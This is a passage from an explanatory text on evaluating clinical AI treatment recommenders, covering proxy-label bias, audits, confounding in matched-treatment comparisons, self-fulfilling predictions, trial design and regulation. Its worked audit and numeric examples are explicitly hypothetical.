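1. Name the decision. In this case it was who should get a place on the programme. For a cancer recommender, it might be whether to add a third chemotherapy drug.
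2. Name the target outcome before looking at which outcomes the dataset contains. Otherwise it is tempting to settle for whatever somebody happened to record.
3. Compare the target with the label by listing what could change one without changing the other. Poor access to care lowers spending but not illness. A fatal infection after a tumour has grown shortens survival but not progression-free survival (PFS).
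4. Check the gap at each score level and in each patient group. Patients with the same score should have the same average target outcome, whichever group they belong to.

If *R* is the score and *H* the target outcome, the last check is whether

E[*H* | *R*, group 1] = E[*H* | *R*, group 2]

The care algorithm roughly met this condition when *H* was cost, but not when *H* was illness. The groups can be defined by age, frailty or hospital as well as by race.

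The third step of the checklist in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) is to consider whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. A checklist makes developers consider the problem, but someone still has to measure how far the target differs from those outcomes or needs. According to *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024), there is no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking deployed models for bias.

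A label audit does not necessarily need a huge dataset. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) tests a method for choosing among the same three labels with 1,024 patients, half Black and half white. But if a cancer dataset contains no quality-of-life scores, auditors can notice the omission without being able to measure how much it matters.

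### Clinical audit

Hospitals were auditing care long before they used machine learning. HQIP's *Best practice in clinical audit* (2012), from the organisation through which NHS England commissions many national audits, describes clinical audit as a cycle of measuring care against agreed standards and acting to meet them. An audit of chemotherapy patients who develop a fever might go like this:

1. Staff agree on a standard: every such patient should receive antibiotics within an hour of arriving at hospital.
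2. They measure what happened to a defined group of patients, with written rules for what counts as meeting the standard.
3. They compare the results with the standard. If 70 of 100 patients received antibiotics in time, clinicians review the other 30 cases to find out why.
4. They change something, for example by keeping the antibiotics in the emergency department.
5. They measure again to see whether the change worked.

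In *Guide for Clinical Audit Leads*, Dixon, Pearce and Smith (2016) recommend looking for the root causes of each shortfall and repeating the measurement promptly. One of their sample goals is to prevent audits from stopping once the findings are reported.

Clinical audit is good at finding care that falls short of a known standard, including when staff misuse or ignore software. But as GPnotebook notes, it relies on a sound standard already existing. A hospital in the 1980s could have set a standard that heart-attack survivors taking encainide should have fewer extra heartbeats. Most of its patients would have met that standard, and the audit would have rated treatment with a drug that increased deaths as good care. Similarly, an audit that checks whether doctors follow a recommender's advice measures compliance rather than benefit to patients.

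### The medical algorithmic audit

Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, adapt a general method for auditing AI to healthcare. Their audit has five stages:

- **Scoping:** auditors write down what the software is for and which health outcomes it should improve.
- **Mapping:** they trace how data reach the software and how staff use its output, then rank possible failures by criteria such as severity and frequency.
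- **Artifact collection:** they gather the datasets, earlier evaluations and descriptions of the model.
- **Testing:** they examine individual errors, compare groups of patients and try difficult or altered inputs.
- **Reflection:** they decide whether to keep, restrict, modify or withdraw the software, and plan the next audit.

Testing can find failures that don't show up in an average. In one audit, software for detecting hip fractures had an error rate of 2.5 percent overall but 50 percent in patients with abnormal bones or joints. Another model, for detecting a collapsed lung on X-rays, had an AUC of 0.94 in patients who already had a chest drain, the usual treatment, and 0.77 in those who did not. It had partly learned to recognise the drain, so it worked worse in the untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis.

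These errors are easy to define because a hip is either broken or intact. A treatment recommendation can't be checked against a clear answer like this, as the colorectal cancer case showed. Auditors who accepted the developer's label as the truth would have approved the care algorithm because it predicted costs well. The scoping stage is the natural place to prevent this mistake, since it already requires auditors to name the outcomes the software should improve.

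Liu and colleagues warn that results in small subgroups need confirmation in larger samples. They note that hospitals often do not routinely record the correct answer once software is in use. They leave open who should conduct the audits, which require both clinical and computing skills.

### Published checks on models in use

Many hospitals do little to check their models. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026) reports that 58.1 percent of hospitals in a national American sample monitored their models after introducing them in 2024. Most of those did not continuously look for drift, a change in patients or practice that can make a model less accurate. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 models that hospitals had put into use. Only 27 percent had been externally validated,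 or tested on patients from outside the development data, and 86 percent of the publications had a high risk of bias.

Most existing checks concern accuracy. The 2026 review describes a COVID-19 diagnostic model whose AUC stayed at about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use, ranging from 0.66 to 0.74. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) summarises an older outside check of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals had installed. The model had an AUC of 0.63, missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis, and produced alerts in 18 percent of hospital stays.

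Great Ormond Street Hospital in London tested a model that predicts how long children with heart disease will stay in hospital. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (2026) describes a six-month "silent" deployment covering 1,052 admissions, in which staff could not see the predictions, so the predictions could not affect care. A hospital could test a treatment recommender in the same way to count how often its recommendations differ from doctors' choices, but this would not show which were better.

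None of these accuracy checks would have exposed the problem with the care algorithm. *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology* (2025) recommends also monitoring a model's clinical impact. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* (2026) calls for studies that include a comparison group treated over the same period and measure outcomes that matter to patients, not only agreement with doctors' past decisions.

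### A worked audit of 200 patients

This example is hypothetical and its numbers are invented. A hospital uses a recommender that maximises progression-free survival (PFS) to choose between two-drug and three-drug chemotherapy for metastatic colorectal cancer. The auditors want to know about survival, side effects and quality of life. They include 200 consecutive patients for whom the software made a recommendation, so that nobody can leave out awkward cases, and follow each for a year.

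The software recommends three drugs for 150 patients and two for the other 50. Doctors follow the advice in 160 cases and depart from it in the other 40, which are called discordant cases. In 34 of these, the doctor gives two drugs when the software recommended three, and in the other six the doctor gives three when it recommended two. In total, 122 patients receive three drugs and 78 receive two.

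Two oncologists who had not treated these patients reviewed all 40 discordant cases without knowing how the patients fared. The treating doctors' reasons for disagreeing with the software were frailty or another illness in 18 cases, the patient's preference in nine, and incorrect or outdated data in the software in five. Nobody recorded a reason in the other eight. In at least 27 cases, the doctor considered something that a PFS label largely leaves out. The reviewers also read 40 randomly chosen cases in which the doctor and the software agreed, because the discordant cases exclude those in which a doctor followed bad advice.

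The auditors collect the outcomes from four sources:

- **Death records.** The hospital's own records show 22 deaths within a year. Linking the patients to the national death register reveals eight more, mostly people who died at home.
- **Emergency admissions.** Reviewers use written rules to decide which admissions were due to side effects. This finds serious harm even if nobody graded the toxicity.
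- **Pharmacy records.** These show dose reductions, which can reveal side effects too mild for a hospital admission. The auditors count only the first eight weeks, to avoid the bias seen with dacomitinib doses in the lung cancer case.
- **A quality-of-life survey at 12 weeks.** Of the 190 patients still alive, 114 reply (60 percent), with an average score of 64 out of 100.

To reduce the bias from missing replies, the auditors telephone 25 of the 76 patients who did not reply, chosen at random. They reach 20, whose average score is 49. Weighting the two averages by the share of patients they represent gives 0.6 × 64 + 0.4 × 49, or 58. This is a better estimate than 64, but it assumes that the five patients they did not reach resemble the 20 they did, and that people answer the same way by telephone as on paper.

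The hospital sets its limits before the audit starts, so nobody can relax them later to save a popular tool. Liu and colleagues call such limits "hard stop thresholds". In this example, exceeding the limit for dose reductions leads to a review, and breaching any other limit suspends the tool.

| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths within a year | 30 of 200 (15%) | 11–21% | 20% or more |
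| Admissions for side effects, three drugs | 28 of 122 (23%) | 16–31% | 30% or more |
| Early dose reductions, three drugs | 55 of 122 (45%) | 37–54% | 50% or more |
| Quality of life, including telephone replies | 58 out of 100 | 54–62 | Below 55 |

All four results are within their limits, but their confidence intervals all extend beyond those limits. The audit therefore gives no reason to suspend the tool, but it doesn't show that the tool is safe. If the true death rate had risen from 15 to 20 percent, an audit of this size would reach the limit of 40 deaths only about half the time. A comparison of two groups would need about 900 patients in each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting such a rise.

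Rare harms are even harder to find. If the software's advice kills one patient in 200, more than a third of audits this size will include no such death. Some failures, such as a recommendation based on another patient's records, should therefore be enough to suspend the tool after a single case. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* also advises suspending a system when it lacks the inputs it needs. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (2026) describes less drastic responses to a decline in performance, including recalibrating or retraining the model.

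In the last step of the label audit, the auditors compare frail patients who had three drugs with others who had the same treatment. The software had predicted a gain of about two months of PFS for both groups, but 10 of the 24 frail patients (42 percent, confidence interval 24 to 61) were admitted because of side effects, compared with 18 of the 98 others (18 percent, 12 to 27). As in the care programme, patients with the same predicted benefit had very different outcomes.

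The recommendation may not have caused the extra admissions, because frail patients might have gone to hospital more often on two drugs as well. Comparing patients whose doctors followed the advice with those whose doctors did not can't isolate its effect either, because doctors mostly overrode it for frail patients, who were more likely to die anyway. Among the 150 patients for whom the software recommended three drugs, 16 of the 116 who received them died within a year (14 percent), compared with 8 of the 34 who received two (24 percent). The confidence interval for the difference also includes zero, ranging from 6 percentage points in favour of overriding the advice to 25 points in favour of following it.

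The hospital could instead look at the 200 patients it treated just before it introduced the software. Suppose 24 of them (12 percent) were admitted for side effects, compared with 37 of the 200 in the audit (18.5 percent). The increase might be due to the software, chance, or something else that changed at the same time, such as a new clinic that sends more patients to hospital. Finding the cause would require a better comparison, ideally a randomised one.

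The hospital can act before it has that proof. It could stop showing the recommendation for frail patients, add the risk of side effects to the screen for everyone else, and repeat the audit on the next 200 patients.

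## The evidence needed before recommendations are used

Many developers test a treatment recommender by comparing how long past patients lived when their treatment matched its recommendation and when it did not. If the matched patients lived longer, the developers conclude that following the model would lengthen life. This test needs only existing records, but the doctors who chose the treatments knew things about their patients that the records leave out. The comparison can therefore favour a model even if following its advice would not help patients.

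### Matched treatment in head and neck cancer

After surgery for head and neck cancer, doctors often give radiotherapy, and they add chemotherapy if the cancer is very likely to return. For patients at intermediate risk, guidelines allow radiotherapy with or without chemotherapy. In *Machine Learning–Guided Adjuvant Treatment of Head and Neck Cancer*, Howard, Kochanny and colleagues (2020) trained three models to recommend which of these patients should have chemotherapy. They used 26,821 cases from an American cancer registry and held back another 6,706 for validation. The models predicted overall survival (OS) rather than a surrogate such as tumour growth.

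One of the models, a neural network called DeepSurv, recommended chemotherapy for 52 percent of patients. In the validation cases, patients whose treatment matched its advice lived for a median of 118.1 months, compared with 90.6 months for the others. The hazard ratio was 0.79 (95 percent confidence interval 0.72 to 0.85).

Differences in patients' fitness for chemotherapy could produce this result. The usual drug, cisplatin, can damage the kidneys and hearing, so doctors tend to avoid it in frail patients. In the registry, 10 percent of patients who had chemotherapy were over 70, compared with 21 percent of those who had radiotherapy alone. The models' inputs included life expectancy and a score for other illnesses, but not kidney function or performance status (a rating of how active a patient is).

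Suppose chemotherapy has no effect on anyone's survival. There are 1,000 patients with extensive disease and 1,000 with limited disease, and in each group 600 are fit and 400 are frail. Within five years, 30 percent of fit patients and 60 percent of frail patients die. Doctors give chemotherapy to 500 of the fit patients with extensive disease but only 100 of the frail ones. They give it to one in five patients with limited disease, regardless of fitness.

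| Disease | Treatment | Patients | Deaths within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extensive | Radiotherapy and chemotherapy | 600 | 210 (35%) |
| Extensive | Radiotherapy alone | 400 | 210 (52.5%) |
| Limited | Radiotherapy and chemotherapy | 200 | 84 (42%) |
| Limited | Radiotherapy alone | 800 | 336 (42%) |

A model without data on fitness would estimate that chemotherapy prevents deaths in extensive disease and does nothing in limited disease, so it would recommend chemotherapy only for extensive disease. Of the 1,400 patients whose treatment matched this advice, 39 percent died, compared with 49 percent of the other 600. If hazards are constant, the hazard ratio for following the advice is about 0.73, even though the chemotherapy has no benefit.

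Testing on held-back patients does not help, because their doctors chose treatments for the same reasons as the training patients' doctors. Howard and colleagues also weighted the comparison, counting patients more heavily if their treatment was unusual for someone with their recorded characteristics. After weighting, DeepSurv's hazard ratio was 0.76. The hazard ratio for another model, a random survival forest, moved from 0.90 to 0.96 and was no longer statistically significant. Weighting can balance only the characteristics that the registry contains.

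Howard and colleagues found no survival benefit from chemotherapy among patients for whom the models recommended radiotherapy alone, and suggest that radiotherapy is enough for this group. Chemotherapy also gives no survival benefit to the invented patients with limited disease, but it is equally ineffective in extensive disease.

The models' inputs also included the radiotherapy dose and the time patients took to complete treatment. A doctor cannot know either for certain when deciding whether to add chemotherapy. Frail patients may need breaks or stop early, so these inputs may partly reflect how well a patient tolerated treatment.

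### Similar comparisons from 2024 to 2026

In *Deep neural network provides personalized treatment recommendations*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the same test for women whose breast cancer had already spread at diagnosis. Their model recommended whether to remove the breast tumour, and in the test data, the hazard ratio for women whose treatment matched its advice was 0.78. In the same records, women who had drug treatment followed by surgery had half the hazard of death of women who had chemotherapy without surgery, after adjustment for recorded characteristics. Yet several randomised trials found that treating the breast tumour did not improve OS, and the paper cites only one that found it did. Part of the gap may arise because women had to survive the drug treatment to have the surgery.

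Such comparisons can produce large differences. In *Evaluating treatment strategies and machine learning based treatment recommendation system*, 18-month survival among older patients with aggressive brain tumours was 34.9 percent when treatment matched the model's recommendation and 15.8 percent when it did not. In patients from outside the development data, the figures were 47.9 and 37.9 percent, but the confidence interval for the matched group ran from 19.6 to 100 percent. *Development of PDAC diagnosis and prognosis evaluation models based on machine learning* makes the same comparison in pancreatic cancer, and *Individualized Analysis of Nipple‐Sparing Mastectomy Versus Modified Radical Mastectomy Using Deep Learning* makes it for two kinds of breast surgery.

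Survival comparisons between patients who did and did not receive the treatment a model chose can depend heavily on which patients are in each group. In *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma treatment*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 to choose treatments for 13,614 Korean patients with liver cancer who had been diagnosed years earlier. The models' choices matched the treatment given in 27 to 33 percent of cases. For ChatGPT, a match was associated with longer survival in early disease (hazard ratio 0.74) but shorter survival in advanced disease (1.65).

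In early disease, patients whose treatment matched ChatGPT's advice also had better liver function than the others. In advanced disease, they had worse liver function, and 62 percent had metastases outside the liver, compared with 24 percent of the others. ChatGPT often recommended supportive care or a systemic drug in advanced disease, while doctors tried to treat the tumour directly in patients who seemed strong enough. The pattern persisted after statistical weighting, but Yang and colleagues attribute it to differences between patients rather than to the quality of the advice. A developer who had tested only early disease could have reported the hazard ratio of 0.74 as a success.

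Fei, Liu and Balakrishnan (2026) are more cautious in *Personalized Treatment Recommendation System in Head and Neck Cancer*, stating that their model's outputs are not causal effects of treatment. They do not claim that patients treated as it recommended lived longer. Patients who had chemotherapy with radiotherapy were on average almost 11 years younger than those who had radiotherapy alone. The model's second most common recommendation was radiotherapy with an EGFR inhibitor, which only 72 of the 3,266 patients had received. The original dataset includes performance status, with only one entry missing, but the model does not use it.

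### Accurate predictions that make care worse

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model can harm patients while its accuracy holds steady or improves. Developers often propose to monitor a model's accuracy after a hospital starts using it, but this monitoring alone can miss such harm.

The main example concerns palliative radiotherapy for patients near the end of life. To spare some patients the side effects, a hospital gives radiotherapy only to those whom a model predicts will live longest. The model predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would have benefited.

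In a hypothetical group of 200 patients, half have slow-growing tumours and a 70 percent chance of surviving six months, with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast-growing tumours and a 50 percent chance with radiotherapy but 30 percent without it. When the hospital treats everyone, 120 patients survive. After it adopts the model and stops treating fast-growing tumours, 100 survive. The model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because survival now differs more between the two groups.

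A beneficial model can appear to deteriorate for the same reason. If doctors start giving a preventive drug to patients at high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of those patients will have one, and the predictions will look worse. The table shows how to interpret a change in AUC in the simple setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse. In that setting, doctors previously treated everyone or no one, the model divides patients into two groups, and the mix of patients stays the same.

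| How doctors use the prediction | Earlier practice | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients with a good predicted outcome | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat patients with a good predicted outcome | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients at high predicted risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients at high predicted risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

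Real hospitals rarely meet these conditions exactly, so the table is a warning rather than a monitoring tool. Checking calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates, would have revealed a change in the radiotherapy example, where the model predicted 50 percent survival for fast-growing tumours but only 30 percent of those patients survived. But calibration also worsens when a model improves outcomes. In the same setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed outcomes, so it was useless for making decisions.

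Retraining on the new records would make the radiotherapy model worse. It would then predict a 30 percent chance of survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, which would seem to justify leaving them untreated. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar risk with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If a hospital denies ECMO to stem-cell transplant patients because a model gives them less than a 10 percent chance of survival, nobody there will find out whether improved equipment could now save them.

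### What each kind of evidence can establish

No single study answers every question about a recommender. The cheaper studies should come first because they can rule out a bad tool before it reaches patients.

| Step | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Justify the endpoint from past trials | Whether effects on the label have predicted effects on the target outcome | Whether this model chooses well |
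| Emulate a trial using patient records | Whether following the model looks better after adjustment for recorded differences | Confounding by anything the records omit |
| Run the software silently | How often it disagrees with doctors and whether it receives complete data | Which of the two choices is better |
| Run a small supervised study | Whether doctors understand and follow the advice, and whether common harms appear | Effects on survival, and rare harms |
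| Run a randomised trial with patient outcomes | Whether patients do better | Very rare harms, other hospitals and later versions |
| Monitor the software in use | Whether patients, practice or outcomes change | What caused the change |

The myeloma recommender imagined earlier would have failed at the first step, because nobody had shown that progression-free survival (PFS) predicts survival for a drug like venetoclax. The colorectal cancer model would have failed at the second step, because only six of its patients had received three drugs.

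In the supervised study, a senior doctor checks each recommendation before anyone acts on it. This protects patients but limits what researchers can learn from it. If none of 50 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be about 6 percent.

Monitoring should cover the outcomes in the hospital's audit as well as accuracy. A hospital can also keep hiding the recommendations from a randomly chosen minority of doctors. If outcomes then worsen only for patients whose doctors see the recommendations, a new clinic or a change in referrals is unlikely to be the cause.

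### Emulating a trial with patient records

Trial emulation means writing the protocol for an ideal randomised trial and following it as closely as existing records allow. The epidemiologists Hernán and Robins set out the approach in *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial When a Randomized Trial Is Not Available* (2016). For the head and neck model, a protocol might look like this:

1. Include only patients who could safely have had either treatment. A patient with failing kidneys would be ineligible, because no trial would randomise that patient to cisplatin.
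2. Start follow-up on the day the doctor chooses the treatment, and give the model only the information available that day.
3. Compare following the model's recommendations with following doctors' usual choices.
4. Count every death from that day, along with toxicity and quality of life if the records contain them.
5. Adjust for the reasons behind doctors' choices, including fitness.

The matched-treatment test usually skips steps 1 and 3. It compares two groups of patients rather than two ways of treating the same patients. Off-policy evaluation, described in the sepsis case, can make the comparison in step 3.

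Starting follow-up on the right day avoids a large error. Suppose 100 patients start chemotherapy with radiotherapy, 100 start radiotherapy alone, and ten in each group die within two months. If researchers assign only patients who complete two months of chemotherapy to the chemotherapy group, they will count that group's ten early deaths under radiotherapy alone. Early deaths will then appear to be 0 of 90 with chemotherapy and 20 of 110 without it, even if chemotherapy has no effect.

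Researchers can check an emulation by comparing its result with that of a randomised trial that has already reported. The breast cancer records would raise doubts, because they suggest a large survival benefit from surgery that most of the trials did not find. A match is reassuring, but it does not guarantee that the records can answer a new question about a different group of patients.

### How many patients a trial needs

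The number of deaths determines how precisely a trial can measure survival. For two equal groups, a significance level of 5 percent and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, the number required is approximately

deaths = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln HR)²

where HR is the hazard ratio. With a hazard ratio of 0.8, this gives about 630 deaths. If 35 percent of patients die during follow-up, roughly the share in the head and neck records, the trial needs about 1,800 patients.

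That calculation assumes the tool changes every patient's treatment. If doctors would have chosen the same treatment anyway for four patients in five, the tool can affect only one in five, and the average effect on the logarithmic scale is a fifth as large. The formula divides by the square of this effect, so the trial needs 25 times as many deaths.

| Patients in the trial | Average hazard ratio | Deaths needed | Patients to randomise |
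|---|---|---|---|
| The tool changes everyone's treatment | 0.80 | 630 | 1,800 |
| The tool changes half of the treatments | 0.89 | 2,520 | 7,200 |
| The tool changes one treatment in five | 0.96 | 15,800 | 45,000 |
| Discordant cases only | 0.80 | 630 | 1,800 |

In a trial of discordant cases, the doctor records a treatment choice before seeing the software's recommendation. If the two match, the patient gets that treatment. If they differ, and the doctor and patient would accept either option, the trial assigns one at random. With disagreement in one case in five, the hospitals would have to screen about 9,000 patients to find 1,800 to randomise, instead of randomising 45,000. Silent running provides the disagreement rate needed to plan such a trial.

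This design has two limitations. Doctors will not randomise a patient whom they consider too frail for the recommended treatment, and frailty or another illness was the most common reason for disagreement in the invented audit. The result would therefore apply only to disagreements in which the doctor considered the recommended treatment acceptable. The trial also measures the effect of receiving the recommended treatment, but in everyday use doctors may ignore the advice. If they followed it in only half of the cases where they disagreed, the average effect would halve again.

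Researchers often measure the effect of the software in use by randomising doctors or clinics instead of individual patients, because a doctor who has learned from the tool carries that knowledge over to patients treated without it. Patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional one provides less information. The required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of patients per doctor and *ρ* is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between doctors. With 91 patients per doctor and a *ρ* of 1 percent, the trial needs 1.9 times as many patients.

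### When a trial on a surrogate is enough

A smaller trial can be enough if earlier trials have already shown that the treatment improves the target outcome. Suppose a drug halves a 10 percent risk of death, but doctors give it to only 60 percent of the patients who should have it. A tool that raises this to 80 percent should lower deaths from 7 to 6 percent. A trial would need about 9,500 patients in each group to detect that fall, but only about 80 in each group to detect the rise in prescribing. The smaller trial is reasonable if the additional patients resemble those in the drug's own trials.

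The same reasoning can apply to a laboratory or physical measurement. Regulators accept lower blood pressure as evidence that drugs for long-term high blood pressure work, because many trials have linked that reduction to fewer strokes. A recommender that chooses among established blood-pressure tablets could therefore be tested on blood pressure over several months. This evidence does not apply to blood pressure during surgery, where trials of higher targets found no clear benefit.

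PFS would rarely be enough for a cancer recommender. Even if PFS passed the trial-level tests described in the myeloma case, developers would still have to record deaths, toxicity and quality of life. A trial that withholds a toxic treatment must also estimate how much worse survival might be without it, because patients need to know this.

### What randomised trials of clinical AI have measured

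*Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (2026), the newest review discussed here, includes 54 randomised trials. It counts one as having a positive clinical result because adaptive phone messages increased daily steps by 19 percent among adults with diabetes and depression, compared with 3.9 percent for a control app. More walking may well help them, but a step count does not show whether their diabetes or depression improved.

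Other reviews describe gaps in the evidence. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* summarises a review by Lam and colleagues of 39 trials, 77 percent of which favoured the AI tool. Only a third reported how patients responded to treatment, and only about a fifth had a low risk of bias. Eight of the 11 studies in *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* reported effects on clinicians, and five reported effects on patients.

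*Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* found heart trials that measured deaths, hospital admissions and major cardiac events, which makes them stronger in that respect, but it found none that asked patients how they felt. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* concludes that these systems change what clinicians do, but that the evidence that they change what happens to patients is considerably weaker. It calls for trials large enough to measure deaths, or deaths combined with organ dysfunction.

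### Fewer rated errors in Kenya

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has measured how the same kind of tool affects both errors and patient outcomes. Its AI Consult software sends a clinician's notes to the OpenAI language model GPT-4o at several points in a visit. The software shows a green, yellow or red signal, and the clinician has to read a red warning before continuing.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between Penda and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool AI Consult. Independent physicians who read the notes found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the AI Consult group. That is about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 percent of the others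 said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant.

A rated error is a surrogate for harm to the patient. The physicians judged written notes, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write more complete notes can improve the ratings more than it improves care. The measured reduction in treatment errors also depended on the rater. It was 13 percent when physicians rated the visits and 22 percent when GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, rated them.

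Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) later ran a randomised trial with treatment failure within 14 days as the main outcome, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomised 103 of the network's clinicians, who saw 9,691 enrolled patients. Treatment failed in 2.2 percent of patients with AI Consult and 2.0 percent without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the tool's favour, with a confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The raw result favoured the control group and the adjusted result favoured AI Consult, probably because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group.

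In the trial, expert reviewers also had 71 percent higher odds of judging the recorded treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had AI Consult. But the trial found no clear difference in correct antibiotic use, unnecessary malaria drugs or treatment for high blood pressure, though some of these comparisons involved few patients. NIHR Birmingham BRC's announcement, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), reports the better decisions in its headline and the lack of a significant change in patient outcomes in its first sentence.

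Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool's effect lies between 13 fewer and one more treatment failure per 1,000 patients. The tool may therefore have a modest benefit that the trial was too small to confirm. Detecting a modest difference in deaths or hospital admissions could take more than 100,000 patients. The trial found no sign that the tool caused serious harm, but reviewers considered 4.2 percent of a sample of its red warnings at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5 percent of those cases, which would have weakened any effect, good or bad.

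### Reporting standards and software rules

The CONSORT-AI reporting standard (2020) covers randomised trials of AI. Trial reports should include the software version, how staff handled its inputs and outputs, and an analysis of its errors. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers small, early studies in live care, including how people used the system. Under two 2024 extensions, SPIRIT-Surrogate for trial protocols and CONSORT-Surrogate for trial results, researchers should state when a primary endpoint is a surrogate and justify its use with evidence. An AI trial that uses progression-free survival (PFS) as a surrogate endpoint should follow both the AI and the surrogate standards.

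American law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* guidance, revised in January 2026, exempt software must support a health professional, must not analyse medical images or signals, and must let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation. ArteraAI analyses biopsy images and the Hypotension Prediction Index analyses a pressure wave, so neither qualifies. The lung cancer tool uses ordinary clinical data, but a doctor would struggle to review the basis of a Q value.

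Companies do not have to give the FDA any evidence for exempt software. For software that counts as a device, the evidence required depends on what the company claims. The FDA authorised ArteraAI Prostate to estimate risk, so the company had to support those estimates but did not have to show that men who took the test lived longer.

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021, though transitional rules let some older software stay on the market until the end of 2028. Software that informs treatment decisions is in class IIa or higher, and in class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. The manufacturer needs an outside assessment and clinical evidence, including evidence of clinical benefit. The definition of clinical benefit includes a positive effect on how doctors manage patients, so a manufacturer may not have to show longer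 survival or better quality of life.

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy in high-risk systems, which include most medical software that needs an outside assessment. A law that came into force in July 2026 postponed these requirements (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they now start on 2 August 2028.

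| Standard or rule | Does it require proof of patient benefit? |
|---|---|
| CONSORT-AI and DECIDE-AI | No, they cover reporting |
| SPIRIT-Surrogate and CONSORT-Surrogate | No, but researchers should justify the surrogate |
| FDA decision-support guidance | No, it explains which software the agency regulates |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Yes, but better patient management can count as a benefit |
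| EU AI Act | No |

A recommender can therefore reach doctors legally without a trial showing that its advice helps patients. Hospitals that want such evidence will often have to ask for it before they buy.

### Adopting sooner or running trials first

One argument for faster adoption is that doctors already miss diagnoses and choose poor treatments, and few of their individual judgements have been tested in a randomised trial. If a tool works, patients go without its benefit while it is being tested. Penda's clinics see more than 1,000 patients a day, and the trial's central estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000. If that estimate applied to every visit, the tool would prevent about five failures a day.

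Software also changes faster than trials can be completed and published. Agweyu and colleagues published their test of a May 2025 version of GPT-4o in June 2026, and they describe their result as a benchmark for its time rather than a fixed measure of what such tools can do. Requiring a new survival trial for every update would effectively ban updates.

But doctors also had good reasons for prescribing the drugs that proved harmful in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. A flawed recommender can repeat one mistake across many hospitals. Once it is in routine use, doctors may be reluctant to randomise patients to care without it, which would make the mistake harder to discover.

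Trials can be quick when outcomes appear soon after treatment. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled their patients in less than three months and followed each for 14 days. The software cost about four cents per patient, and clinicians could ignore it. A hospital network can introduce tools like this in stages, randomly choosing which clinics get them first. Patients in the early clinics get any benefit right away, and the later clinics serve as the comparison group.

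Cancer treatment is a harder case, because survival can take years to measure and the wrong drug can kill. The argument for a trial before use is strongest when a recommender would add a toxic treatment or withhold one known to lengthen life, and weaker when it only reminds a doctor of a treatment that trials already support for that kind of patient. Developers can reduce the problem of updates by keeping the model unchanged during the trial, then testing later versions on the cases where their advice differs from the tested version's. If an update changes the recommendation for 2 percent of patients, the earlier trial still covers the other 98 percent, as long as the patients and the available treatments have not changed.
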